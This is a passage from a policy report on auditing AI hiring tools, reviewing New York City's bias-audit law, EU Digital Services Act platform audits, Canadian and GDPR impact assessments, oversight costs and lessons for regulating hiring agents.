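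The investigation is convincing on the narrow questions it addressed, but it can't show whether OpenAI's repairs will work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already called for inquiries into root causes, including whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address them. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's request for a government investigation supported by independent auditors. Such an investigation would not need OpenAI's agreement on which questions to ask.

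An employer can put these terms in its audit contract to avoid negotiating them during a crisis. The contract for the hiring agent could let the audit firm choose the dates and questions after an incident, search the logs itself, and publish its own statement about any redactions.

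## What earlier audit and assessment laws achieved

New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU began requiring yearly audits of the largest online platforms at about the same time. Canada's and the GDPR's requirements for impact assessments are older. These laws show how companies, auditors and regulators behave once audits or assessments are required, though none was written for AI agents.

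### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses one must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people or scores them above the median, by sex and race, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

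The law sets no pass mark, so an employer with a very poor ratio can publish it and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice. The sample was largely made up of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. The students also missed some audits, which two employers supplied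 when the researchers later wrote to them.

### Why a missing audit is not a violation

The study doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. One employer may therefore need an audit while another using the same software doesn't. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

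An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that violate the law. Fourteen audits would mean 70% compliance if 20 of the 267 employers used a covered tool, but 7% if 200 did.

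An employer using the hiring agent could easily avoid such a law. The law clearly applies when the agent's ranking alone determines who is rejected. But once a recruiter has to approve each rejection, the employer can argue that the recruiter's judgement counts for more than the ranking. Requiring this approval, a safeguard that resulted from the impact assessment, could therefore end the employer's duty to have a bias audit, even if recruiters spend 19 seconds on each CV.

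Employers also have a financial reason not to publish bad results. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting all year costs at most $547,500. A published audit with bad ratios could help someone win a discrimination case worth much more. Several auditors said in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This may be why only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although some auditors said that many, if not most, tools on the market would fall below that threshold.

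Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly recruiters judged them without the tools, which the audits don't measure.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts with the nine in 386 less than it seems to, because each audit contains many ratios and the later study covers far more reports.

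Missing data was the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Suppose a group has *a* applicants, of whom the tool selects *s*, and another *x* applicants gave no details. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would be somewhere between

s/(a + x) and (s + x)/(a + x).

Suppose 40 of a group's 100 applicants are selected, and the most successful group has a selection rate of 50%. The published ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants didn't state their group, the true ratio could be anything from 0.53 to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could test this way might actually be below 0.8. They consider it unlikely that all the applicants of unknown group belong to one group. If those applicants resemble the known ones, the share falls to 28%.

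Some audits had little connection to actual hiring. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too little of its own, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers can also pool data with others that use the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

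The audits are meant to be annual, but the researchers found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even those pairs were hard to compare because, without a version number, nobody could tell whether a changed ratio reflected a new version of the tool, different applicants or a different choice of data. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one.

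### How the city enforced the law

In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of Local Law 144 enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

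The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, including issues with the auditor's independence and the data used. Because the review covered only companies that had published audits, it couldn't estimate how many employers had failed to publish a required audit.

Researchers and the Comptroller disagree about the cause. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it. The department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better checks of audits, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about or to fully investigate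 the 17 that the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account is consistent with DLA Piper's.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. That may change, since WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner (Sam Levine), more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools.

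### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest precedent for repeated audits of systems that keep changing. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year. Three large accountancy firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) did 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*

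KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so the analysis partly covers its own work.

| Result | First year (19 reports) | Second year (23 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| Single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
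| Single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

These auditors were much more willing to report failures than New York's, partly because the law gives them a list of obligations to judge. The overall opinion hardly changed because one negative finding makes it negative. If a platform had 30 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each, it would have an 84% chance of failing at least one. The findings on single obligations are more informative, and they suggest progress. For example, auditors gave no negative opinions on recommender systems in the second year, although they still wanted clearer explanations of how those systems weigh factors. But results on content moderation got worse in several areas, including handling users' complaints.

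Part of the improvement may come from how KPMG counts. The three shares for single obligations add up to 100%, so they appear to leave out cases where the auditor reached no conclusion. If so, a platform's score can improve when its auditor stops giving an opinion, which is roughly what happened at X.

### The case of X

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on parts of X's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to public debate. No other auditor did so that year. Among other failures, FTI found that X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never produced it. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating the same obligations and might disagree with FTI.

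X then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions, in many cases, on obligations that the Commission is investigating. BDO followed that advice. According to KPMG's comparison, every conclusion BDO reached on an individual obligation in X's second report was positive, some with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations. Facebook and Instagram, which also faced many investigations, received no overall opinion.

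In the first year, auditors had already declined to give a conclusion on systemic risk for four other platforms for the same reason. The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. As a result, the public gets no auditor's opinion in the cases that worried the regulator most.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The Commission bases its decisions on its own findings, so the fine isn't evidence that the audits worked. KPMG counts 15 Commission investigations up to that point. Three of them had ended, two with binding commitments and one with the fine.

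### Auditing a system that keeps changing

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines four of the first reports, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to see how auditors had tested algorithms. The auditors followed a standard derived from financial auditing, which assumes that a working control will keep working unless someone changes it.

The auditors had to check whether users could change how each platform recommends content. EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. It compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing a setting, and checked that the option on Facebook and Instagram existed and was easy to reach. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, said it couldn't determine whether the options had worked throughout the period because it lacked the evidence "to assess all the changes made to the recommender systems". TikTok, whose auditor was the most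 open about the limits of its evidence, received a negative conclusion, while the other platforms received positive ones.

The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe better tests. But YouTube's auditor published no accuracy figure to support its finding that the platform classified minors and adults with "reasonable accuracy," so outsiders cannot check that finding.

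Solarova and colleagues recommend adding tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts posing as teenagers and young adults with the same interests use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days, and the auditor compares how many personalised advertisements each group sees. Such tests can track changes in a system, but they are expensive to build, and the researchers acknowledge that existing ones have been hard to replicate.

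### Canada's assessments and data protection assessments

Impact assessments have left much less public evidence than audits. Since April 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for new automated decision systems and publish the result. In 2024, the Tracking Automated Government Register, compiled at Western University in Ontario, listed about 300 automated tools, nearly all federal, while the government's portal held fewer than 20 assessments. As in New York, these figures don't give a compliance rate, because the rule exempts older systems and covers only tools that help make administrative decisions about people or businesses. But citizens usually couldn't find out whether a particular tool needed an assessment.

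The GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish their data protection impact assessments, so the evidence about them comes mostly from cases that reached a court or the press. These cases show that some organisations skip the assessment and others do it badly. In July 2020 the UK government admitted that it had launched England's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme without an assessment. A month later, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its assessment had wrongly assumed that the technology didn't interfere with people's right to privacy.

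An assessment can also change a product. In 2018 the Dutch justice ministry published an assessment of Microsoft Office that found the software was sending Microsoft large amounts of data about how civil servants used it. The ministry negotiated new terms, and Microsoft changed the software. But the ministry was buying for the whole central government, and a single employer using an AI agent for hiring would have far less influence over its vendor.

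### What the duties cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated the costs for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000. Meeting the Act's requirements would cost the supplier €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on staff time for human oversight.

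The €8,000 figure for oversight of the hiring agent looks too low. At €40 an hour, it pays for 200 hours, enough to read 6,000 rejections at two minutes each. Reading all 27,000 would take 900 hours and cost €36,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fee. An employer that budgets only for the certificate will probably make up the difference by cutting the time recruiters spend on each CV.

### Do weak audits do more harm than good?

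Critics of these laws argue that a poor audit is worse than none, because it gives a system credibility it hasn't earned. In New York, for example, one vendor claimed that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green. Gerchick and colleagues also found an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even where it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

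Defenders reply that even weak audits create records that didn't exist before. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments* calls the first platform reports a step forward in accountability and transparency. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) is far more critical but still finds some useful disclosures in the audits, such as the benchmarks platforms had set for themselves. The critics' own research also supports this reply. The Comptroller could find 17 potential violations, and Solarova and colleagues could compare how two audit firms had tested four platforms, only because the reports were public.

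The reply is convincing for reports that outsiders can read and check line by line, but not for unpublished audits or a vendor's claim that its product is "bias-free". The studies also didn't measure whether anyone hired more fairly, or whether buyers and applicants believed the vendors' claims. The sensible response is to keep the audits but require anyone who advertises one to link to the full public report.

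### Lessons for agents

Whether an employer needs an audit should depend on facts that someone can check, such as whether an agent's permissions let it send rejections, and not on how much weight a recruiter gives to its ranking. Employers that use an agent in hiring but consider it exempt should have to file a short declaration, so that a regulator knows how many have claimed an exemption and can test a sample of the claims.

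Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits state the tool's version and that a public agency keep every report permanently. Both recommendations matter more for agents, which change more often than most scoring tools. The platform audits also show that an auditor has to collect evidence throughout the year, because TikTok's auditor could not reconstruct the changes afterwards.

X's change of auditor complicates the case for rotating auditors. A fixed term protects an auditor from pressure, but if a company can end the contract early and choose the next auditor, it can use the change to escape criticism. A law on AI agents could require the company to explain why it changed auditors early, and require the new auditor to report on every unresolved finding from the previous one.

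Other parts of these laws would work poorly for agents. New York's ratio measures only who gets selected, so an agent could have a perfect ratio and still email applicants' CVs to a stranger. Data pooled across employers is also unsuitable for auditing an agent that remembers its own recruiters' feedback, because other employers' results don't reflect how that feedback has changed its rankings.

The EU's system of supervision depends on covering only about 25 very large services, each with a budget for yearly audits and a regulator that follows it closely. Thousands of employers may use hiring agents, too many for any regulator to read all their reports, so a regulator would have to select some at random and repeat the auditor's tests. Outsiders can't easily check these agents either. A researcher can open a hundred test accounts on a video platform without taking up anyone's time, but a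 hundred invented job applications would take up hours of recruiters' time, and the replies wouldn't show whether the agent or a recruiter had made the decision.
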